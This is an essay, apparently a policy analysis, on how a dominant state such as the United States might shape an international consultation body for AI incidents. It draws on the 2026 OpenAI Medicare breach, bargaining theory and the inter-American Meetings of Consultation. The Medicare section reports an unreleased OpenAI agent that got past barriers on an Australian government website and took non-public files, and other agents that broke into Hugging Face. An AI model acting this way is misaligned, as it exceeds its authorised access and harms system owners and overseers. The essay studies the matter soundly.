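# Designing an international consultation body for AI incidents when one state dominates

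## What is a consultation body, and why propose one for AI incidents?

A consultation body is an arrangement under which states may or must discuss a threat together, but which has little or no power to order action. Some have a permanent headquarters and staff, while others are little more than a promise that ministers will meet when one of them asks. Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, for example, any ally that thinks its security is under threat can bring the matter to the others, who are then obliged only to discuss it.

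In September 2026 a group of national leaders proposed something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other tasks, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A series of AI incidents prompted the proposal. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, or comes close to it, through misuse, malfunction or unauthorised action.

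The members of any such body would be unequal. The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so it could obtain most of the evidence about an incident and could often respond without consulting anyone. A dominant state is one like this, whose resources, information and ability to act alone far exceed those of the other members. How much it controls a body that only consults may depend on how the other members set that body up. The main choice is between ministers who meet when called and a standing board.

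### Consultation and its neighbours

Consultation is easy to confuse with four other things that governments do after an incident.

Notification is a formal report from one state to others, or to a body, that an incident has occurred. The information goes one way, and the process can end there. Consultation begins when the recipients can ask questions, compare the report with their own information and say how they intend to respond. A company that warns a foreign agency about its own product is making a disclosure, not a notification in this sense, because no state takes responsibility for the warning or its accuracy.

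An investigation establishes what happened, which requires access to logs, machines and staff, and usually a legal power to demand them. A consultation body seldom has that power, so its members discuss findings that others produced, often the state or company whose conduct is in question. A regulator makes or applies rules that bind companies and can punish breaches. In a collective decision, states commit themselves, by vote or unanimity, to a joint step such as a sanction or a common ban. Consultation may lead to such a decision if all the members want one, but taking part commits nobody to it.

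A consultation body cannot compel its members to act, but that is also the reason to propose one. A government that would never let other states regulate its companies might still agree to meet with them after an accident. The drawback is that the same government can attend, listen and change nothing.

### Two forms, and what can vary within them

An ad hoc ministerial meeting brings ministers together to discuss a single matter. Someone entitled to call the meeting requests it, governments agree on a date and agenda, and ministers briefed by their own officials meet and issue a statement. The next incident requires the whole process again. A standing board consists of national representatives who sit continuously or at short, fixed intervals, so they can add an incident to an existing agenda. They know the previous cases and each other, but they rank below ministers and must usually consult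 their governments before promising anything.

The two can be combined, with a board that handles routine cases and calls in ministers for grave ones. Within either form the founders still have to settle six further matters:

- The convening right is the power to make a meeting take place. One member can hold it alone, or a set number of members together, or an official. If a meeting needs everyone's consent, the state with most to explain can prevent it.
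- Membership may cover every state that wants to join, only those that host developers, or some group in between. Companies and technical institutes may attend as observers or stay outside.
- Voting matters even where the body cannot order action, since members must still adopt agendas, requests for information and public statements. They can do that by majority, by consensus or with extra weight for some members.
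- The chair can rotate, go to an elected person or fall to whichever state hosts the meeting. Whoever holds it usually settles the order of business and the first draft of the text.
- A secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares papers, keeps records and circulates information. An ad hoc meeting can borrow one from the host government, which then writes the papers.
- Access to evidence can mean a summary from the host state (the state in which the developer is based and can be compelled to give information), direct answers from the company, or a technical team with sight of the logs.

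The last of these is unusually hard for AI incidents. A foreign government can photograph troops on a border by satellite, but it has no comparable way to see what an AI system did during an internal test on a company's servers, as Australia learned in 2026.

### The Medicare case

Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 it still ran an old website where researchers could look up aggregate Medicare statistics. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. It had asked the agent to research public medical spending on the internet.

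The fullest account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics site, got past the barriers there and retrieved non-public files along with public ones. This happened before dawn on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. (An early wire report, KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), has 18 July, which the tabled documents contradict.)

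Nobody noticed the Medicare episode until OpenAI found it while following up a worse one. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and the company then reviewed billions of test and training runs to see what else its agents had done. Its security team had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, and OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

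The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and reached the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. The following Tuesday they confirmed the vulnerability, graded the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber and signals intelligence agency) and took the site offline. The directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team the next day, then helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for the following week. On 18 September an aide to the responsible minister read that OpenAI was publishing six other incidents and asked whether this one would be next. The agency's security chief hoped the company would promise to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The news did not reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator or Australia's own AI Safety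 Institute until 19 September.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and OpenAI knew for at least 29 days before Australia did. For the last nine days, the information was inside the Australian government, mostly at one agency. KBIA reported that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

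Ministers took care not to exaggerate the harm. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor and said the agent's contact with three other government sites was entirely normal and involved only public information. The count had grown by 6 October, when OpenAI appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state sites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

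Altman declined to attend that hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew in and apologised in his place. Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts before it spoke and, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, because its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical counterparts instead of ministers. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI now reports cases before it fully understands them, and that it had told the New South Wales government about a further hack within 48 hours.

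The government's rapid review ended in November with 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted on 10 November without releasing the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a small site that tracks such cases, quotes from the recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Others cover protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, and a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by one's own AI model. The headlines that followed used stronger language than "consider", but Albanese did go further than the recommendations. He promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and legislation in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Business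 Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) also reports that the planned duties include independent evaluation of models.

The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics. The article also says the agent broke no current law, which is a strong conclusion given that no prosecutor has tested the case.

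### Whom could Australia ask?

Australia eventually got answers to most of its questions for OpenAI. It learned what the agent was doing, which files it read, when OpenAI noticed, and why the company waited. But OpenAI chose when to send the first email, which address to send it to, and which executive came to Sydney. Both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that for now the decision was their own, according to CNA. High-level contact did not make up for the missing duty. Marles had met Altman earlier in September, about a week before the government heard of the breach, if the chronology in HeadTopics is right. It is not public whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

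Other questions were for the United States government. Did any American agency know in August, and would it have told the Australian government? Would the US government compel OpenAI to hand over logs if the company refused an Australian request? Have other American developers had similar cases and not disclosed them? According to press accounts, Albanese raised the matter with Altman. They don't mention an approach to the US government, though Australia may have made one privately.

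Washington may not have been able to say much. The United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel in September. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that before either government can notify the other, it needs a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold. The same holds between allies, since a host state can pass on only what its companies have told it.

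Australia also had questions it could not put to anyone. Information Age reports that OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this type. Each organisation knows its own case, but only OpenAI can compare them to see whether the same fault keeps recurring, whether it is getting worse, or whether some countries are affected disproportionately. No one outside the company could say whether the search was complete. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case, but Australia had no means of checking that either.

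States had also not agreed on an escalation threshold, the level of severity at which they must report or discuss an incident. One Australian agency graded the breach as low impact, while the prime minister spoke of extreme concern. Both descriptions are defensible, because little of value was lost, but an AI system had entered a government's computers without permission and its makers took weeks to notice. Two governments could disagree in the same way about the same facts, and they had no designated forum for discussing it.

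A sceptic can fairly reply that the case calls for better domestic reporting procedures, not a new international body. A reporting law would address the 29 days during which OpenAI knew and said nothing. A monitored inbox and a list of people to telephone would address the nine days after that. Australia is already working on a reporting law, and the 48-hour warning to New South Wales suggests that OpenAI has already changed its habits. Foreign ministers would also hardly have travelled to discuss an incident involving a statistics website.

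Much of that is right, and it narrows the case for consultation to the questions that domestic law handles badly. A national regulator can fine a company for failing to report on that nation's systems, but it will have trouble obtaining records about a hundred other victims or agreeing with the host state on what counts as serious. The Australian government seems to see this gap. Under the *Terms of Reference* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet issued for the rapid review, the work was also meant to inform Australia's part in a global approach to common standards for incident reporting.

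### What dominance means here

National strength in AI is usually measured by a country's share of the leading models and of the computing power that trains and runs them. The United States ranks first on both. For an incident body, it is more informative to ask the narrower question of who holds the evidence, who can force its release, and who can manage without the others.

The Sydney hearing is a fair example of the first point. The AI developers named in press accounts of it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, are all American. Information Age reported that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its own inquiry, using around 7,000 dedicated processors to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour. Few governments could repeat that work even if OpenAI gave them the data.

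The American government can force companies to release evidence, but it may not already have that evidence. In the Medicare case, a private firm held the information and may have told the American government no more than it told the Australian government. American dominance over evidence is therefore partly potential. It would become actual if Congress or an agency required developers to report, because other states would then depend on what the American government decided to share.

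The third point is a state's outside option, meaning what it can achieve by acting alone or through another forum. The United States can change the rules for its developers by itself, and it can deal with Beijing directly. Australia's alternatives are weaker. It can attach conditions to operating in its market, as its planned law does. It has also refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training their models, so it has something the companies want. Some of its security agencies have urged the government to let frontier developers train models in Australia in exchange for "access and influence" over leading systems. A country that does this becomes a host state on a small scale and gains some power to compel developers.

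The United States is harder to describe as the single dominant state because China's leading models trail the American ones by months. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the United States keeps an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. On some matters, then, two states are strong, and each has the power to question its own developers but knows little about the other's. If the agent in the Medicare portal had come from a Chinese laboratory, Australia would have had to seek answers from Beijing, and the United States would probably have been asking too.

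## How does a dominant state influence a body that only consults?

A consultation body gives no orders, so the dominant state seldom needs to block one. Instead, it influences whether governments meet at all, what they discuss, what they know by the time they meet, and what a member stands to lose by disagreeing. Almost all of this influence is informal, meaning that it comes from sources outside the written rules, such as aid, pressure, staff appointments or control of information. Stone (2013) argues that models have little explanatory power if they treat an organisation's legal text as a description of how its members interact.

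### Seven routes

The simplest way for a dominant state to influence the body is to prevent it from meeting, which is easy when every member must consent to a meeting. This is harder if any member can call one, but the dominant state can still ask the caller to wait for more facts, offer a private briefing instead, or send a junior official so that the meeting carries little weight. A standing board gives it fewer chances to do this because the members meet regularly, whether or not anyone calls a meeting.

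A dominant state can also influence the body through its agenda, which shapes what members discuss. In the UN Security Council, the rotating president has some control over the agenda and over the order in which members vote on amendments (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006, *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*). Sponsors of a resolution also tend to know beforehand how each member will vote, so failed resolutions are rare, and the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote. An agenda can also frame the same AI incident in different ways. For example, "Intrusion by an American company's agent" and "security of old government websites" would both be accurate titles for a discussion of the Medicare case, but they would lead to very different discussions.

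For AI incidents, control of information is probably the dominant state's strongest route to influence. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) don't have to collect data on each other's balance of payments, because the fund's staff collect, check and publish the data. Nobody does the same for the logs of AI systems. A host state that has the logs can, without lying to anyone, give two close allies a full briefing and everyone else a summary, and ask the two allies to keep quiet about the difference. However, the host government may know little itself, as the Medicare case suggested, which would limit its influence.

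A dominant state can also reward agreement or punish dissent. Kuziemko and Werker mention that Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the Security Council's authorisation of force against Iraq in the first Gulf crisis. Most of the likely members of an AI forum are too rich for aid to matter much. Early access to models, export licences for advanced chips or a place in a joint testing programme would tempt them more.

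A dominant state can also gain influence more slowly through the secretariat, whose staff write the first summary of an incident and decide which government to telephone about it. At UNICEF, the UN children's agency, for example, every executive director from 1947 until Kuziemko and Werker published their study was American, and the agency made some policy decisions in consultation with the US State Department. At an ad hoc meeting, the government that lends the staff has this influence from the start. In either case, many of the specialists who can interpret a frontier model's logs are likely to have worked for one of the developers.

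Sometimes a dominant state acts first and consults afterwards. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba the day before the Organization of American States voted to support it. By then the other members could only endorse the decision or object to it. After an AI incident, the American government might order a developer to shut a system down and inform its partners the next day. That could be right, because some incidents require action before members can meet. But the other members will have trouble telling those incidents from ones where consultation was merely inconvenient.

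Finally, a dominant state can take an issue to another forum. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal describe how the countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the obvious forum, to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had better means of enforcement. The United States could likewise take an AI incident to its bilateral channel with China instead of a wider body.

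Weaker states can also leave the body or build their own. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) interpret China's proposal for an open-membership AI body as such a move, made out of dissatisfaction with the existing, mostly Western-led forums. They scored fifteen AI institutions and instruments on whether each had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and the Chinese proposal got one point out of five. Announcing a rival forum is easy, and a threat to leave for one carries more weight when the body would lose access to that state's evidence.

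### Do votes in a small council attract payment?

Kuziemko and Werker's study of aid to Security Council members is the best-known evidence on rewards. Ten of the Council's members are temporary, serving for two years without the option of immediate re-election. Each gains a vote and then loses it on a fixed timetable, so its aid can be compared before, during and after its term.

Their main data set covers American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, with 5,425 country-year observations. They regressed the logarithm of aid on whether the country was on the council that year. Country fixed effects controlled for lasting differences between countries in how much aid they received, and year fixed effects controlled for changes in total aid. The regression also allowed each region its own trend.

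American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 percent while the country was on the council. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to about 150 percent.

The variation between years is more convincing than the average. Kuziemko and Werker counted *New York Times* articles that mentioned the Security Council and sorted the years into three groups. Members received essentially no extra aid in the years with the least coverage, but nearly 170 percent more in the years with the most. A country campaigns for its seat years ahead and can't know whether its term will coincide with a war, so the difference is hard to attribute to the kind of country that wins election.

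The timing of the aid also fits. Aid was at its usual level the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, roughly doubled by the second year of service and then fell back. There are two innocent explanations for the increase: a seat might draw attention to a country's needs, or the country might have been gaining international standing anyway. In either case, we would expect the aid to last or to start rising earlier.

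Some of the money seems to have come through the United Nations. Council members' aid from all UN agencies combined rose by an average of 8 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the most newsworthy years, however, their aid from UNICEF rose by 63 percent, while none of the other four agencies examined showed a significant increase. UNICEF was also the agency over which the United States had most influence, so this is some evidence that a state that controls one body's secretariat can use that body's money to buy votes in another.

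The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. To take logarithms, Kuziemko and Werker had to replace zero aid with one dollar. On that scale, going from no aid to $13,000, roughly the smallest amount in the data, is a larger increase than going from $13,000 to $100 million. When they dropped the country-years without aid, the premium in newsworthy years fell from about 170 percent to about 40 percent. In that smaller sample, council members received about 41 percent *less* than usual in the quietest years, which vote buying would not explain. Kuziemko and Werker call their results robust, which is fair for the existence of a premium in important years but not for its size. Their 2004 draft, which used a different measure, estimated that American economic aid rose by 77 percent in a typical important year.

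As its authors acknowledge, the study also cannot show that the payments changed votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a later working paper, partly fills this gap with data on how council members voted between 1960 and 2015. It links votes to two kinds of reward, with American bilateral aid going to allies and IMF loans to countries that the American public regards with more suspicion. The paper's explanation is that a government uses an international organisation when it would rather its own voters did not notice the favour. These findings support the claim that votes are rewarded, but leave it less clear that the rewards buy votes, since an ally that gets aid after voting with the United States might have voted that way without it.

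It is not obvious why anyone would pay temporary members of the Security Council, because they have so little voting power. A standard index cited by Kuziemko and Werker gives each permanent member 19.6 percent of the power in the council and each temporary member less than 0.2 percent. If the aid to temporary members bought anything, it was probably the appearance of wide support, which the index does not measure.

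A seat on a consultation body would bring its holder less money. The aid data suggest that payment depends on how much a decision matters, and the body's members vote on agendas, requests for information and statements, none of which can authorise a war. Payment would also be harder to detect on a standing board with permanent members, because they would hold their votes every year and there would be no years without a vote for comparison.

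### What acting alone is worth

A dominant state can get agreement either by offering rewards or by needing it less. Suppose an AI incident calls for a response and, on an arbitrary scale, acting alone is worth 6 to the dominant state, while joint action with the other members is worth 10 before any concessions. The state will concede at most 4 to get joint action, because a larger concession would leave it worse off than acting alone. If acting alone is worth only 3, it will concede up to 7.

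In a body that only consults, a concession might be access to logs, a delay before a decision, or a critical sentence in the final statement. The figures of 4 and 7 are upper limits on these concessions. If the other members want concessions worth at least 2 before they will cooperate, the two sides can settle anywhere between 2 and 4 in the first case, and between 2 and 7 in the second. If acting alone is worth 9 to the dominant state, no bargain is possible and it consults only as a courtesy.

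The value to the United States of acting alone depends mostly on where the system is and who has legal power over it. It is high if an American company runs the system on American servers and the government can demand records and order a shutdown. It is lower if copies are already running abroad, or if the incident began in a Chinese laboratory. Other states can also lower it. For example, several states with large markets could announce that they would suspend a developer's products if its government refused to consult on an incident.

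Joint action is worth more to the dominant state when other members have something it lacks, such as logs from their own networks or police powers over a suspect. Delays and leaks reduce that value. Members can also raise it by adding other issues to the bargain, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

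Approval from other states can be valuable in itself. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that this is why powerful states pursue coercive policies through international organisations when they could often proceed without them. Approval from members with varied interests gives foreign governments and their publics information about the powerful state's intentions and the likely consequences of its policy. Approval from a group of close friends is much less informative. A dominant state that controls a body too thoroughly therefore reduces the value of the body's approval, which in the example means that the 10 falls towards the 6.

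*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) uses a formal model of bargaining in which several states hold vetoes and one of them, a superpower, can also act outside the council. The other states accept compromises they would otherwise veto because the superpower could act without them. The compromise is usually not the superpower's first choice either. Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied the argument to Syria, where the United States had threatened air strikes over chemical weapons and then agreed with Russia on a disarmament plan to put before the council.

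Voeten also shows how the bargaining can fail when others doubt that the outside option is credible. Suppose acting alone is worth 6 to the dominant state, but the others believe it is worth 3 and hold out for concessions of 5. Joint action would then leave the dominant state with 5, so it acts alone, although both sides would have preferred joint action with concessions of 3. This could easily happen after an AI incident, because foreign governments, and even Washington itself, may not know how much control Washington has over a developer.

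The model applies only partly to a consultation body, where no member can veto another's actions. Members can withhold their approval and cooperation, but they cannot make an American response unlawful by voting against it. They therefore have less to bargain with than Russia or France has in the Security Council.

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) gives a less comfortable account of why weaker states agree. Some states have what he calls "go-it-alone power", meaning they can set up an arrangement without the others and thereby end the status quo the others were content with. In one of his cases, Mexico had little interest in free trade with the United States until Canada signed its own agreement and Mexico risked losing out to Canadian exporters.

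Suppose the present situation is worth 5 to a small state. The United States and two allies then create an incident forum, and companies begin to report to its members first. Staying outside is now worth 1 to the small state and joining is worth 3, so it joins voluntarily, but it is worse off by 2 than before the forum existed.

### Why a strong state might accept rules

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) offers one explanation, based on the settlements that followed major wars, of why a dominant state might agree to a standing board when it can do so much alone. A state that has just won a war has more power than it can expect to keep. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and coercing them all indefinitely would take a lot of resources. So it offers to limit how it uses its power now in exchange for an order that the others will still go along with when its lead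 has shrunk. Nobody will believe in the limits unless they are hard to escape, so permanent institutions are more useful than promises.

For AI, this would be an argument for the United States to set up a board soon, while it still leads. But Ikenberry was describing states that had already won, and the US lead over China is measured in months. A government that close to its rival may value secrecy this year more than goodwill in ten years.

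In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal argue that states design institutions deliberately to further their own goals, and that designs differ because the problems states want to solve differ. Several of their conjectures are relevant to an AI incident body. They expect states to centralise more tasks when it is hard to observe what others are doing, when the facts themselves are uncertain, and when there are many participants. In their usage, centralisation can be as modest as an office that collects information, which they call the least intrusive kind, and need not involve enforcement.

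They also expect the states that contribute most to get more control, as with weighted voting in the IMF. And they expect states to want vetoes when they cannot foresee what an institution will face. AI incidents are hard to observe and foresee, and the United States would contribute most of the evidence. By this reasoning, the natural design is a standing office that gathers information and gives the United States extra votes or a veto.

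The reasoning is less reliable as a forecast. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, considers the same approach applied to bodies without a treaty or much permanent structure, and finds the explanation weak and incomplete. As his title suggests, he wants more attention paid to states' preferences and power. AI incidents may well call for a secretariat, but that need will not produce one if the state with most of the evidence prefers not to have it.

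In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), a study of the IMF, the WTO and the European Union, Stone explains how strong and weak states can agree on rules. Formal rules generally protect the weak, while informal practices let the powerful set those rules aside when they care enough. A state with good alternatives to the organisation cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it on an issue it cares about intensely, so a body that always insisted on obedience would lose that state. But each use of the informal privilege reduces the organisation's legitimacy somewhat, and if a state uses it constantly, nobody else will value the organisation.

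The earlier numbers can show why both sides might accept this. Imagine ten incidents, with joint action worth 10 in each. Acting alone is worth 3 to the dominant state in nine of them and 9 in the tenth. The rules require it to concede 5 every time. If it always obeyed, it would get 50 in all, against 36 from always acting alone, so it would gain from a promise to obey. But in the tenth incident it would get 9 by breaking the promise and 5 by keeping it, and the others know this in advance. With an unwritten understanding that it may act alone in the rare grave case, it gets 54, and the others still get their concession in nine incidents out of ten, though not in the one that worried them most.

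### What a standing board would change

These writers were not concerned with AI incidents, and most of them were not thinking of bodies that only consult. Applied to a standing board, their arguments lead to different expectations:

| | Would the dominant state accept a standing board? | What would happen to its influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Koremenos and colleagues | Yes, if incidents are hard to observe and it gets a larger share of control | Depends on the voting and veto rules more than on permanence |
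| Ikenberry | Yes, preferably while its lead is large | Falls, in exchange for lasting cooperation |
| Stone | Yes, if it can go its own way when the stakes are high | Falls in routine cases, survives in grave ones |
| Gruber | Yes, if it can start without the others and set the terms | Grows, because the others cannot afford to stay out |
| Voeten | Only if it expects better bargains than it would get alone | Changes little unless the value of acting alone changes |

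Ikenberry and Gruber disagree most sharply, and full attendance at the board's meetings would not show which of them is right. Koremenos and colleagues assume that states gain from membership over the long run, since they would otherwise leave. Gruber would reply that a state can be better off inside a body than outside it and still wish the body had never existed. Checking for this requires knowing what the smaller members could do before the board was created. If Australia could previously get answers directly from OpenAI but then had to wait for a summary from Washington, the board would have left it worse off in that respect, even if it attended every meeting.

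A second disagreement is over whether centralising information affects control. Koremenos and colleagues treat centralisation and control as largely separate, and say that centralising the collection of information usually has little effect on who controls an institution. This is plausible for trade statistics, which every member has some way of checking, but doubtful for AI incidents, where the state that supplies the evidence can shape the discussion without extra votes. A secretariat would reduce that advantage if it also received reports from victims and could compare them across countries, but not if it only filed what the host state sent.

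Whether the body is permanent probably matters less than Ikenberry would hope and more than Voeten's model implies. Representatives who meet every fortnight learn how their colleagues behave, including how often the dominant state's threats to act alone are real. That should prevent some failures caused by other states asking for too much. Regular meetings also give the dominant state more chances to use its influence, in drafting, appointments and informal conversations as well as in votes. An ad hoc meeting offers fewer such chances, but it also has few established rules that weaker members can appeal to, and the dominant state may have settled its position before the others have read the papers.

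## What happened when ministers met only when called?

Between 1939 and 2019 the foreign ministers of the American republics held thirty Meetings of Consultation, each called to deal with a particular matter. The United States, which had far more money and military power than any other member, took part throughout. The meetings are an imperfect model for a body that only consults, because a 1947 treaty allows two-thirds of the members to order sanctions. More depended on their votes than would depend on votes in an AI incident forum.

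The United States wanted permanent machinery rather than meetings held only when called. It asked for this in 1936 and apparently again in 1938, but Argentina led the opposition both times.

### The committee the United States wanted

In January 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to the heads of the other American republics to propose a special conference on keeping the peace. The timing was good because the League of Nations was in crisis and Roosevelt had begun to abandon the interventions that had made Latin American governments distrust the United States. All 21 republics attended the conference in Buenos Aires that December.

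On 7 December Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, released a draft treaty that would have set up a Permanent Inter-American Consultative Committee of foreign ministers. Friede (1937) describes its articles in *Die Interamerikanische Konferenz zur Sicherung des Friedens*. Governments would have had to report to the committee on how they settled their disputes. The committee could have reminded them of their obligations and offered to mediate, and neither side could have begun or prepared for hostilities while the committee deliberated. If fighting broke out and neither side declared war, the committee would have decided whether a state of war existed. If it found that one did, neutral members would have had to stop arms exports and loans to both sides. But any government could also have recognised a state of war on its own, so the United States would have kept some freedom to act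 if the committee hesitated.

Friede, a lawyer at a German institute of international law, called this a pan-American counterpart to the Council of the League. It would have combined the two forms, since it was permanent in law but made up of ministers, who could hardly have met all year.

Some Latin American governments objected because they did not want to weaken their ties with Europe and the League. Others disliked the embargo because they thought that if neutral states treated both sides alike, the better-armed side, usually the aggressor, would benefit.

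At earlier conferences American delegations had pushed their plans through. This time, Friede writes, the United States did not want to revive distrust of its power, so it let Argentina introduce a weaker pact first. The conference adopted the Argentine pact unanimously, which made the American plan for a committee formally redundant. The pact obliged governments to consult when war threatened. If a war outside the Americas endangered them, they would also discuss acting together if they wished. Friede doubted that such a vague duty would be of much practical use. Hull's treaty also passed, but with an optional embargo and no committee.

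Carlos Saavedra Lamas, the Argentine foreign minister, explained part of his thinking in a newspaper article the following month. Argentina had insisted on removing any reference to an attack from Europe, he wrote, because it would imply "a kind of Monroeism". He meant the Monroe Doctrine, under which the United States had claimed the right since 1823 to keep European powers out of the hemisphere. Charles Fenwick, an American international lawyer, quotes the article in *The Inter-American Conference for the Maintenance of Peace* (1937).

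The outcome does not seem to have depended on Saavedra Lamas alone, because Argentine policy stayed much the same after he left office in February 1938. In office he had opposed Hull on "virtually every issue", according to John Bratzel's dissertation about him, and Hull was angry enough to complain to Argentina's president. In October 1938 the American ambassador, Weddell, reported in *The Ambassador in Argentina (Weddell) to the Secretary of State* that the new minister, José María Cantilo, would oppose an American League of Nations at the next conference. Cantilo wanted instead to consult on matters such as customs, immigration and frontier police, and to let diplomats attend so that meetings could happen quickly. Argentina seems to have been willing to consult more often, and at a lower rank, as long as the subject was not war.

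### How meetings on request came about

The next conference opened in Lima in December 1938, when Hull was worried about German and Italian influence in Latin America. Charles Thomson, who wrote *The Lima Conference* on his way home from it, says the American delegation had brought a draft for joint defence against outside attack. The draft reportedly included a permanent consultative commission, again made up of the foreign ministers.

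Twelve countries around the Caribbean, from Mexico to Venezuela, gave the American programme substantial support. Argentina, Uruguay, Paraguay, Bolivia, Chile and, to a lesser degree, Brazil opposed it. According to Thomson, the Argentines explained that the opponents' economies depended on European markets and that many of their people had family in Europe. Argentina also preferred worldwide organisations to regional ones, and had long considered the United States its main rival in the hemisphere. Thomson points out that Washington had behaved in almost exactly the same way at Havana in 1928, when it resisted political ties with the other republics.

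Hull probably had a majority, since the twelve and the United States made 13 out of 21. But he had followed a policy of unanimity on important decisions since 1933, and a vote would have isolated Argentina. He dropped the commission and accepted an Argentine text with minor changes. The delegates had argued over the declaration for a fortnight, according to Time magazine. The Eighth International Conference of American States' *Declaration of Lima* (1938) provided that the foreign ministers would meet when this seemed desirable and "at the initiative of any one of them", in each other's capitals by rotation and without formal protocol. Thomson thought this a small but definite advance on the pact of 1936, which had not settled how consultation would work.

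So the ad hoc form began as a compromise. Colombia, Guatemala and the Dominican Republic had proposed an American league or an American court before the 1936 conference. The main resistance came from Argentina and Chile, which insisted on the ad hoc form. They were larger and had alternatives in Europe and the League of Nations. In terms of the bargaining models, these outside options were good enough for them to refuse a league or court.

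The evidence about motives is thin. The State Department's *List of Papers* for 1936 notes that nobody seems to have reported the Buenos Aires proceedings systematically for its files, and Thomson knew of the Lima draft only secondhand. The proposals tied a permanent committee to other commitments, an embargo in 1936 and joint defence in 1938, so it is hard to tell which part Argentina minded most. One clue is that the embargo survived Buenos Aires in a weaker form, while the committee disappeared.

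### From emergency meetings to conferences

The first Meeting of Consultation opened in Panama on 23 September 1939, three weeks after war broke out in Europe. The third was held in Rio de Janeiro in January 1942, after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Chile requested the meeting, and the United States sent its own request the next day.

Fenwick (1942), in *The Third Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs at Rio de Janeiro*, recalls that few people in 1936 or 1938 had expected more than a confidential gathering for emergencies. Instead, ministers arrived with teams of experts and discussed almost every aspect of relations between their countries. At Rio the subcommittees met at the same time, and often did not know what the others were doing. El Salvador complained that a delegation interested in several problems could not follow them all. Meetings that start from nothing each time favor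 governments that can send a large staff, because a small delegation will miss much of the discussion.

The United States wanted every republic to break relations with Japan, Germany and Italy, but Argentina refused to accept a binding commitment. Fenwick records that Argentina proposed reversing two words in the Spanish text, changing "cannot continue" relations to "can not-continue" them, which would have made the break optional. The ministers recommended a break without requiring one. Chile took a year to follow the recommendation, and Argentina took two.

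The meetings also produced permanent bodies. The State Department's *Establishment of the Inter-American Financial and Economic Advisory Committee* records that the ministers created that committee at Panama. At Rio they agreed to set up a political defence committee in Montevideo and the Inter-American Defense Board. The United States had failed to get one permanent committee for everything, but it was getting several with narrower tasks.

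### The rules of 1947 and 1948

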